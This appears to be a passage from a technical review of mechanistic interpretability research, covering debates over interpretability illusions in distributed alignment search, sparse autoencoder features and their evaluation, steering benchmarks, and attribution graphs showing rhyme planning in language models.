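Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accepted the mathematics but rejected the word "illusion". They argued that the test for illusions also classifies as illusory some directions that everyone would accept. They used a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' paper with the activations *h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0 and *h*₃ = *x*, and the output 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, so the network copies its input through *h*₃. Patching *h*₃ from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead gives the activations (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5.

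Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the *h*₃ direction, which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shortened vector raises the output only to 1.8, or 20% of the original effect, so the direction that carries the signal fails the test. By the same calculation, the supposedly illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect. Rescaling what remains of each direction to length 1 makes both patches give the full output of 5. The test cannot separate the two directions in this network because the output depends on only one combination of activations, and both directions partly overlap with it. In GPT-2, however, the test did distinguish the feed-forward direction from the residual-stream one.

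Wu and colleagues also questioned the experiments, arguing that flipping 4.2% of predictions means DAS failed to find anything in the feed-forward layer. The other measure, the share of the model's preference for the right name that a patch removes, can be high even when the prediction hardly changes. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes about half of the preference, yet the model still chooses the same name. Makelov and colleagues had defended this measure because several components often contribute to one signal, so three that each removed half of the preference could together reverse the choice. This defence is reasonable, since a count of flipped predictions misses partial contributions.

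The criticism of the experiments on facts is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model repeat the source's answer, and there is no reason to expect it to work for other facts. But in the experiment on names, they tested the directions on new names, objects and sentence templates.

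The reply also contains a new test of the indirect-object circuit. DAS found the position signal in the residual stream after layer 8 with 70% accuracy, but with 0% accuracy in every individual head in that layer. Heads 6 and 10, which the original study had singled out, reached less than 20% together. The signal seems to be spread over more heads than the circuit's labels suggest, though accuracy here again means only the share of predictions flipped.

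The remaining dispute is about what counts as part of a network's mechanism. Wu and colleagues regard a pathway that only an intervention can activate as a real property of the network. Makelov and colleagues argue that such a pathway does not explain how the network normally behaves. They concede that the feed-forward layer might contain two meaningful directions whose effects cancel, but think this is unlikely to occur in every layer where such directions can be found. They also concede that, after a rotation of the toy network's activations, the illusory direction looks like the faithful one. They therefore assume that boundaries such as those between attention heads and feed-forward layers are meaningful. Their position is more convincing for claims about what the network does on ordinary inputs, because no ordinary input activates the pathway. The distinction matters less to a researcher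 who only wants to control the network.

### Maps that can match any algorithm

DAS rotates the activations, which is a linear operation, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows non-linear maps between activations and an algorithm's variables. Méloux and colleagues had found several algorithms that matched the same tiny network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved much more generally, in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it.

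The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every layer has some activation leading to each possible output. The network must also have enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order. Under these conditions, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input from the activations, carry out the algorithm's step that the researcher attributes to the network, and choose new activations that produce the required answer.

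Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice, using small reversible neural networks as maps on Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm for the indirect-object task recorded the order of the names, then used it to choose the answer. The maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The largest model could do the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

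Findings about where a network holds information can also disappear when the maps are more flexible. Sutter and colleagues trained a three-layer network to decide whether two pairs of items were alike, meaning that the items were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, the network's match to an algorithm that checks each pair separately became much worse in the third layer, but with non-linear maps it was nearly perfect in every layer.

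Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the theorem, but only helps if the network represents the variable linearly. The dilemma resembles the earlier dispute over powerful probes, which researchers never fully settled. Requiring the map to work on new cases is more promising, because the theorem shows only that a perfect map exists, not that it can be learned from limited data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their learned map had low accuracy on the indirect-object task.

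Ordinary unseen prompts are not a sufficient test of a learned map, because maps trained on random networks had already passed such a test. The test cases have to differ from the training cases in a way that makes memorised details useless, and how different they should be remains a matter of judgement. If a researcher trains the map on every relevant case, none are left for the test.

### Activations that no input produces

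Patching often produces activations outside the region where natural activations lie, and the patched state (0, 1) in the two-unit example is an extreme case. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with natural activations that fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre, so it lies outside the disc. They proved that patching coordinates will eventually leave the region of natural activations unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes.

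They then found that three methods shifted language models' activations away from their natural distribution: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and the version of DAS used on Alpaca.

Such a shift is harmless to many claims if it does not affect later layers, and it can even be useful. Li and colleagues deliberately created Othello boards that no game can reach, and the network's predictions still followed the rules. But an intervention can be misleading if it produces the expected answer by a route that the network never otherwise uses.

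Grant and colleagues built a small example network with three hidden units, in which a positive total means class A. Natural inputs from class A activate the first or second unit, and none activates the third. Adding the average difference between the classes to one input from class B raises its total from 0 to 0.5, so the network assigns it to class A. The whole increase comes from the third unit, but a researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the intervention had reproduced the normal mechanism.

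The side effects may also appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, the same intervention makes the model output class A in some contexts and an unrelated class C in others, including contexts where it would not normally output C.

To reduce the shift between patched and natural activations, Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS training that keeps each patched activation close to the average of natural activations with the intended variable values. On Alpaca, a small penalty reduced the shift without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. When they trained DAS with the penalty alone in an artificial task, the distance between patched and natural activations fell from 0.032 to 0.007. The directions learned this way also transferred better to unfamiliar classes. Across 30 runs, the size of the shift during training explained 73% of the variance in how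 well they transferred.

A smaller shift in the activations makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them out, and Grant and colleagues have no general method for recognising harmful shifts. Checking every context is infeasible, so they recommend that researchers test an intervention in several contexts and report how far it moves the activations.

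## Sparse autoencoders and their features

Patching and distributed alignment search can only test variables that a researcher has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large dictionary of directions from the activations alone, and people or language models then try to work out what each direction means. Researchers hoped that these directions would be the features the network itself uses.

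### More features than dimensions

The motivation for SAEs is superposition, the overlap between feature directions that may explain polysemantic neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced it in tiny networks that compress a list of feature values *f* into a shorter vector *x* and then try to restore the list. In the notation of *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), such a network computes

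*x* = *Wf* and *f*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*x* + *b*),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and each column of *W* is the direction for one feature.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how often they were zero. When they were rarely zero, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was zero 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

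The pentagon shows why this works and when it fails. Suppose the five directions have length 1, neighbours are 72° apart, and *b* is −0.31 for every feature. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, its reading is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. Its two neighbours have readings of cos 72° − 0.31 = 0, and the other two readings are negative, so ReLU sets them to zero. The network recovers the right feature, but with a reduced value. If features 1 and 3 are both active, however, their sum points along the direction of feature 2, and only feature 2 gets a positive reading. Superposition therefore suits features that are rarely active together.

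The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space can grow exponentially with its number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues still thought it "very unclear" what their results implied for real networks. They also had no settled definition of a feature. They preferred to define it as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but admitted that this was slightly circular. The lack of a settled definition matters for SAEs because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against.

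Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (*Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023) tried to prevent superposition by training models in which very few neurons were active at once, but the neurons remained polysemantic. They explained why with an example that has one on–off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token. If the neuron responds only to context A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, so the polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Bricken and colleagues therefore gave up on changing the model and decomposed its activations after training.

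### What an SAE learns

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a longer list of feature activations *f*ᵢ, and the decoder uses these to approximate *x* as a weighted sum of directions *d*ᵢ:

*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ · (*x* − *b*) + *c*ᵢ),

*x̂* = *b* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ.

Training adjusts the encoder vectors *e*ᵢ, the directions *d*ᵢ and the offsets *b* and *c*ᵢ to minimise the average of

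‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σᵢ *f*ᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, increases with the total activation, so most features are zero on most inputs. A larger *λ* gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The directions have a fixed length of 1, since the SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty by halving every activation and doubling every direction. Later designs enforce sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps only the *k* largest activations for each token, BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU sets activations below a learned threshold to zero.

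This loss does not measure whether the network uses a direction. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would show whether an SAE was working but found none that satisfied them, so they relied on inspection, reconstruction error, how often features were active, and tests on toy models.

### The first evidence

*Towards Monosemanticity* studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons in its feed-forward part. The main SAE had 4,096 features and learned from 8 billion activation vectors. The most detailed evidence was for four features, which responded to Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing computer data as text. The researchers chose these features because a program can recognise such text.

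Arabic script made up 0.13% of the model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the Arabic feature, and 98% of those that activated it strongly. Even the neuron whose activations correlated best with the feature responded to a mixture of languages. Subtracting the feature's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, and holding features at a high value produced text that matched their labels. SAE training doesn't use a feature's effect on the output, so the match between what activates the feature and how it affects the output is independent evidence that the model uses it. An SAE trained on a second model with a different random starting point also had an Arabic feature, and the activations of the two features had a correlation of 0.91.

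To find out whether typical features were as clear, one author rated 412 samples from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The samples covered the whole range of activation, because labeling a neuron by its top examples alone can mislead. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and a score above 8 counted as quite interpretable. Features also scored higher in an automatic test. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote a label for each feature and neuron, then used the label to guess which tokens that feature or neuron would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% by chance.

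To test reconstruction, Bricken and colleagues replaced the feed-forward activations with the SAE's approximation and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. The damage was 21% of that caused by setting the activations to zero, so they reported that the features recovered 79% of the layer's contribution. An SAE with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues developed the approach independently in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024) and also presented it as a remedy for polysemantic neurons.

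### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were "dead", meaning never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

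The best-known feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge, and some weaker ones were on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers fixed the feature at a high value, Claude kept mentioning the bridge in its answers.

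Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out how this kind of steering works. The experimenter changes one feature's activation from *f*ᵢ to a chosen value *α*, decodes the result, and adds back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Everything except the chosen feature cancels, which leaves

*x*′ = *x* + (*α* − *f*ᵢ)*d*ᵢ.

The SAE therefore contributes a direction and a current activation, and any other method of finding directions could supply an alternative direction. *Scaling Monosemanticity* did not compare its steering with such alternatives, or with simply asking Claude to talk about the bridge. The demonstration shows that the direction can control the topic, but not that an SAE is a particularly good way to find such a direction.

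The interpretability ratings also relied on a weak comparison, because they compared SAE features with neurons, and researchers had turned to SAEs because neurons were hard to interpret. Bricken and colleagues did train an SAE on a version of their model with shuffled weights as a control. Many of its features responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file", and the researchers could not make much sense of the rest. But they judged this by inspection and gave no scores, and single-token features are easy to label and should do well in an automatic test.

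### Whether the features belong to the model

Heap and colleagues (2025) later supplied the missing scores. They trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports, found features that seemed interpretable. As with probes, a good score can therefore come from structure in the text alone. This is consistent with the inspection by Bricken and colleagues, who found a difference in how rich the features were, but it means that the usual scores measure that difference poorly. It does not affect the evidence from interventions on the Arabic feature.

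Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learned different features. If an SAE recovered the network's own full set of features, one would expect each run to find the same ones. The features may still be real, since two SAEs might find different parts of a larger set, but the dictionary of features from a single SAE is a poor inventory of what a network represents. *Towards Monosemanticity* reported close matches between features from different models, but these features were hand-picked and may be the ones most likely to recur.

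The size of the dictionary also affects what counts as one feature. In one of Bricken and colleagues' SAEs, more than a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Leask and colleagues (2025) argued that SAEs do not find canonical units, because larger dictionaries contain information that smaller ones miss and many features can be broken down further. On this view, the number of features a model has depends on the purpose of the analysis.

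Chanin and colleagues (2024) identified feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific one activates instead. The SAE's loss can cause this. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" by two perpendicular directions of length 1, *u* and *v*. The activation for "short" is *u* + *v*. An SAE with one feature for each direction reconstructs this perfectly by activating both at 1, with a sparsity penalty of 2*λ*. An SAE with a feature for *u* and another for (*u* + *v*)/√2 can reconstruct it perfectly by activating only the second, at √2, with a penalty of about 1.41*λ*. The feature for *u* then looks like a detector of words that start with S, but does not respond to "short".

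Bricken and colleagues had seen similar gaps. Their Arabic feature was not active on the prefix that means "the", and another Arabic feature was active in exactly those places. A label based on examples where a feature is active will not reveal such gaps, so someone who uses the feature as a detector would have to look for inputs where it should be active but isn't.

### Known features in artificial data

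Because the true features of a real model's activations are unknown, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created activations from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation vector from about 20 of them. They trained four SAE designs with the correct number of features and sparsity. They counted a true feature as recovered if some direction in the dictionary had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

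When all features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of the three, found 3 of 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%, so the task was solvable. In a more realistic version, the most common features occurred in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about three in a million. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%.

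In the realistic version, the SAEs mostly recovered the common features. Under the chosen distribution, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, so an SAE can reconstruct well after learning a small part of the dictionary. Rare features contribute so little to the loss that training puts little pressure on the SAE to learn them. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to find a rare but dangerous behaviour. The result for the version with equally common features is more troubling, because differences in frequency cannot explain why the SAEs reconstructed the data with directions that matched almost none of the true ones.

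The artificial features were independent, unlike features of language. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a benchmark with more realistic correlations between features, and TopK again came closest to the true features. But on activations from a language model, TopK had no such advantage over its partly random versions.

### Partly random autoencoders

For that test, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that could learn less:

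- **Frozen decoder:** the directions *d*ᵢ stay at random values, and the encoder learns normally.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction may move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at or above 0.8.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder vectors *e*ᵢ stay random, and the SAE learns only activation thresholds and the decoder.

They used four measures. The first was explained variance, and the second was how accurately a language model could use a feature's label to predict whether the feature would be active on a text. The third was the accuracy of a probe limited to the one or five features most relevant to a concept. The fourth was causal editing, in which they transferred selected features from one word to another, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French.

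The abstract reports that the baselines match ordinary SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). But these figures come from different baselines, which the table separates for BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 160 active features.

| Version | Explained variance | Probe, one feature | Probe, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
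| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No baseline matches the ordinary SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder comes closest in probing but does badly at editing, where the soft-frozen decoder does well despite its worse probing results. Korznikov and colleagues also drew the frozen decoder's directions to match the covariance of real activations, so the directions were not entirely arbitrary.

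The editing score averages success at changing one attribute with success at preserving others, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The fully trained SAE scored 0.22 above that baseline, and the SAE with a frozen decoder only 0.05 above it. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and did no better than chance at probing, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE of the same design. The similar scores in that model mainly show that none of its SAEs edited much.

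The soft-frozen version matches the ordinary SAE at editing, but its directions are far from random. A vector of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction *u* has the form 0.8*u* + 0.6*w*, where training can set *w* to any perpendicular direction of length 1. Training can therefore determine 36% of the vector's squared length. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with a given feature. A soft-frozen direction can reach about 0.6 if training aligns *w* with that feature.

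Korznikov and colleagues calculated that the chance of a given feature lying within the permitted range of any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This calculation rules out an exact match, but not a partial match far stronger than chance.

The researchers also tightened the limit to 0.95, which leaves about 10% of the squared length free, and the editing score fell only to 0.681. With frozen directions drawn the same way, it was 0.562. A small learned part seems to restore most of the editing ability, although scores varied by 0.03 to 0.05 between runs. This supports the researchers' observation that SAEs reduce their loss quickly while their directions are still close to where they started, but it gives little support to the idea that random directions do as well as learned ones.

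A feature's interpretability score depends on when the feature is active, which the encoder determines. The soft-frozen SAE had a normally trained encoder, so its score of 0.88 in the main results (0.87 in the abstract) does not show that random features are interpretable. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 (guessing would give 0.5). The score can therefore distinguish learned activation patterns from random ones, at least when the random ones are fully random.

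Korznikov and colleagues' own significance tests also favor ordinary SAEs. Across the models and layers, ordinary SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each version had only three runs, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the versions perform equally well.

The results still support the narrower conclusion that a high score on these measures does not prove that an SAE has found the network's features. For example, with a frozen encoder, the best of 73,728 random activation patterns scored 0.638 on probing, well above chance, so some of an ordinary SAE's probing score comes from the size of its dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and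 reporting the gap on each measure separately.

### Whether SAEs are useful

An SAE might be useful even if its features were not the ones the network itself uses, as long as it did some job better than simpler tools. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested this for probing, including in conditions that should favour SAEs, such as scarce or mislabelled training data. Probes on SAE features had no consistent advantage over ordinary probes on the raw activations. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results on practical tasks, including detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts, and gave SAE research a lower priority.

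These comparisons are demanding but fair. An SAE computes its features from the same activations that an ordinary probe reads, and it loses whatever it fails to reconstruct. It can help a probe only by narrowing the choice of directions to useful ones, which should matter most when labels are scarce. The comparisons don't test whether SAEs can suggest concepts that nobody had thought to label, which is one of their purposes.

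Steering got a systematic test in AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025 under a title announcing that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". It asks a model to follow an ordinary instruction while an intervention pushes it towards a concept, such as baseball. Another language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

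score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept).

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, while a zero on any criterion makes the whole score zero. A model that talks only about the Golden Gate Bridge would therefore fail, however strong the steering. SAEs did poorly. Prompting the model to include the concept worked best, ahead of LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights. Jørgensen and Hansen object that models are trained to follow prompts, which makes prompting a hard baseline to beat. But anyone who wants to control a model can use a prompt, so the comparison is relevant to whether SAEs are useful for steering.

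### Better labels for the same features

AxBench took its SAE features and their automatic labels from Neuronpedia, a public website. If a feature concerned sport in general but was labelled "baseball", steering with it would fail the test even if the steering had a clear effect. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore chose and labelled features using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag their own questions. They looked for features active in posts with a given tag and inactive in others, then filtered these by an estimate of each feature's effect on the output and kept the best 50. They also tuned the steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all.

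In Gemma-2-9B, steering with these features did about as well on several forums as LoRA did in the published AxBench results, but not as well as prompting. The researchers had tuned their method on layer 32, but it also worked on layer 17, which they had not used for tuning. Randomly chosen features with their Neuronpedia labels performed much as AxBench had reported.

The tie with LoRA is weak evidence because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the original benchmark and did not run LoRA on the new concepts. Prompting also scored better on the new concepts than on the old ones, which suggests that the new ones were easier and that LoRA might have improved too. The comparison with prompting is more reliable because both methods were tested on the same concepts. The gap between those two had mostly closed on the rating for including the concept, so the new labels did describe what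 the features make the model write about.

The reply changes the explanation of AxBench's result more than its practical lesson. Part of the failure came from the labels, the choice of features and the use of a single steering strength, rather than from the directions in the dictionary. The features that the new method selected steered better than random ones even with their original Neuronpedia labels. The claim that SAE directions are inherently poor for steering no longer looks right. But the improvement required thousands of labelled posts, and much of the appeal of SAEs was that they needed no labels. A researcher with labelled examples can also compute a steering direction without an SAE, and Jørgensen and Hansen did not compare their features with directions found that way on the same data. They call steering "controlled damage" and think it is mainly useful for checking what a feature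 means.

*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) reports a case in which SAE steering beat prompting. The task was to make a model ask a particular kind of question about a topic, such as one about causes or evidence. Morise combined up to 100 features into one direction, using more than 10,000 example questions of each kind. In Gemma-2-9B, steering produced the intended kind more often than prompting did for five of the seven kinds.

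The comparison somewhat favours steering, because Morise reports the best result across many steering strengths. The other steering method in the main comparison also used SAE features, so the experiment does not show whether a direction computed directly from the same examples would have worked as well.

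## Attribution graphs of large language models

A dictionary of features lists properties that a network may represent, but it does not show how one feature leads to another. Researchers therefore began to build circuits from these features instead of from attention heads or neurons. By 2025 they could draw such a circuit for a single answer from a commercial language model.

### From a list of features to a circuit

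In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs throughout Pythia-70M, a small language model. An SAE's features and its reconstruction error add up exactly to the original activation, so the researchers could treat both as components of the model. They used gradients to estimate the effect of patching each component, then kept the components and connections with the largest effects.

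Their main test was verb agreement, such as choosing "have" over "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They measured each circuit's faithfulness as the share of the model's performance that the circuit kept on its own. On sentences they had not used to find the circuits, fewer than 100 components explained most of the performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. This comparison overstates the features' advantage, because some of the components were errors, and one error can contain far more information than one neuron. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

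The circuit the researchers interpreted in detail was less complete, because they raised the threshold to keep the labelling manageable. This left 86 components and a score of 0.21, so the interpretation covers about a fifth of the behaviour.

The features were still useful in practice. In one experiment, a classifier learned to distinguish professions using training data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. Ablating the features that a person judged irrelevant to the task raised its accuracy on balanced data from 61.9% to 88.5%.

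### Building a substitute model

SAEs describe the activations before and after a feed-forward layer, but not how the layer turns one into the other. A transcoder is trained to imitate the layer. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders with the same kind of loss as an SAE, but measured the error against the layer's output instead of its input. When two features are at the same token, the earlier feature *i* directly contributes *f*ᵢ(*d*ᵢ · *e*ⱼ) to the input of the later feature *j*, where *f*ᵢ is the earlier feature's activation, *d*ᵢ is the direction it writes and *e*ⱼ is the direction feature *j* reads. Only *f*ᵢ depends on the prompt, so researchers can study the connection *d*ᵢ · *e*ⱼ without choosing any examples.

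Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this approach to whole models at Anthropic. Their method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how features led to one output on one prompt, in six steps:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from one layer and help to imitate the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. Substituting it for the feed-forward layers gives a replacement model.
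2. Run the original model on the prompt and freeze its attention weights, along with the factors that normalise its activations.
3. Add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the original layer.
4. Calculate how much each token, feature and error contributes to every later feature and to the output. With attention frozen, a feature's input is simply the sum of these contributions.
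5. Remove the parts with little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by about 20%.
6. Group features with similar roles by hand. Three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, for example, become one box in the final diagram.

Without the error terms, the best replacement for an 18-layer research model predicted the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The 50% figure does not apply to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the commercial model they also studied. Haiku's largest transcoder, with 30 million features, had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model's.

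Including the error terms makes the output match exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the mechanism is right. A better measure is the share of the output that the graph traces back to the prompt. To calculate it, Ameisen and colleagues rescale the contributions to each node so that their sizes add up to 1, then multiply along each path. Suppose the output takes 0.8 of its input from a feature and 0.2 from an error term, while that feature takes 0.75 from a word in the prompt and 0.25 from another error term. The word's influence is then 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and the remaining 0.4 comes from errors that nobody can interpret. In one example graph, the share traced back to the prompt was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with separate transcoders for each layer.

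To check the graphs against the original model, the researchers ablated features on 20 prompts. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because with attention frozen, ablating a feature almost has to change its direct neighbours as the graph predicts. Effects further along the path are a real test, and the substitute model was less reliable on those. When the researchers disturbed both models in the same way, the changes were similar one layer later but diverged considerably over later layers.

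Freezing attention also leaves out what determines which words the model attends to. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", the graph shows that "Sally" in the prompt promotes "Sally" as the answer, but not why the model attends to that word. The account of induction heads had explained this four years earlier.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one of the paper's best-known examples, the model received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph suggested that the model had candidate rhymes before it began the second line. The researchers had expected it to write most of the line before choosing a rhyme.

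At the word "it", features for the word's sound activated features for rhymes with "it". These activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the newline token between the two lines. The "rabbit" features contributed to the model's choice of "rabbit" several words later. A second graph, for the word "like", suggested that the "rabbit" features also helped to prepare the comparison leading up to that word.

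Lindsey and colleagues tested this by changing the features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model rewrote the line to end naturally in "habit". They also suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" while adding a "green" feature from another poem, and repeated this at each token. Only the intervention at the newline changed the final word. Adding "green" is the more informative part of that test, because the "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only at the newline, so there was nothing to suppress elsewhere.

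In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word in 70% of cases. In one poem, whose first line ended in "light", the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", a sensible line that ends in the added word instead of a rhyme.

These experiments support a causal claim for the carrot couplet, where suppressing the model's own candidate word changed both the ending and the words before it. The 25-poem test shows that adding such features is often enough to set an ending, but not how often Haiku uses them without intervention. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model does not always plan.

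### One prompt and a whole task

The researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases were successes. They called these cases "existence proofs", evidence that a mechanism operates in some contexts. Readers therefore cannot use them to estimate how often Haiku plans, or how often a graph would mislead someone without further experiments to check it.

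Claims about the indirect-object circuit and the agreement circuits of Marks and colleagues are broader, because each circuit has to work on many sentences. Testing a circuit on unseen sentences can show whether it fits only the examples used to find it. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure whether their simplified diagrams were sufficient, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognise a problem as mathematical. They relied on interventions chosen for each case, and typically reported the layer at which an intervention had the most effect.

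A single-prompt graph doesn't require anyone to invent a template or guess the mechanism first, but combining many graphs into a general account is difficult. The researchers collected twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, although people would naturally describe several as "say *during*". Grouping features by hand hides this variation, so two diagrams with the same labels may not describe the same components.

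### Planning in open models

Haiku's weights are private, so outside researchers had to look for the mechanism in other models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for generating attribution graphs, and a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia.

The most direct follow-up on planning is *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026). Ameisen had also worked on the Haiku study. Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and required two things of a plan. It must cause the model to produce a particular later word (forward planning), and it must shape the words before that one so that they lead to it (backward planning).

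The largest model planned over short distances. When asked to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", it activated features for "accountant" before writing "an". Ablating such features made "an" less likely in sentences where it was the correct article.

In couplets, by contrast, the graphs showed the models starting the second line with little planning, then drawing the rhyme from the first line as the end approached. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the original rhyme's features at the end of the first line and amplified those of another rhyme. The larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60% for the 14-billion-parameter model, so the test supported forward planning.

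To test for backward planning, researchers removed the last word from lines written with and without this steering, then had the steered model finish both. The model was about equally likely to end either kind of line with the new rhyme, so steering had not made the earlier words lead up to it any better. Larger models did sometimes plan a short closing phrase, such as "in the night".

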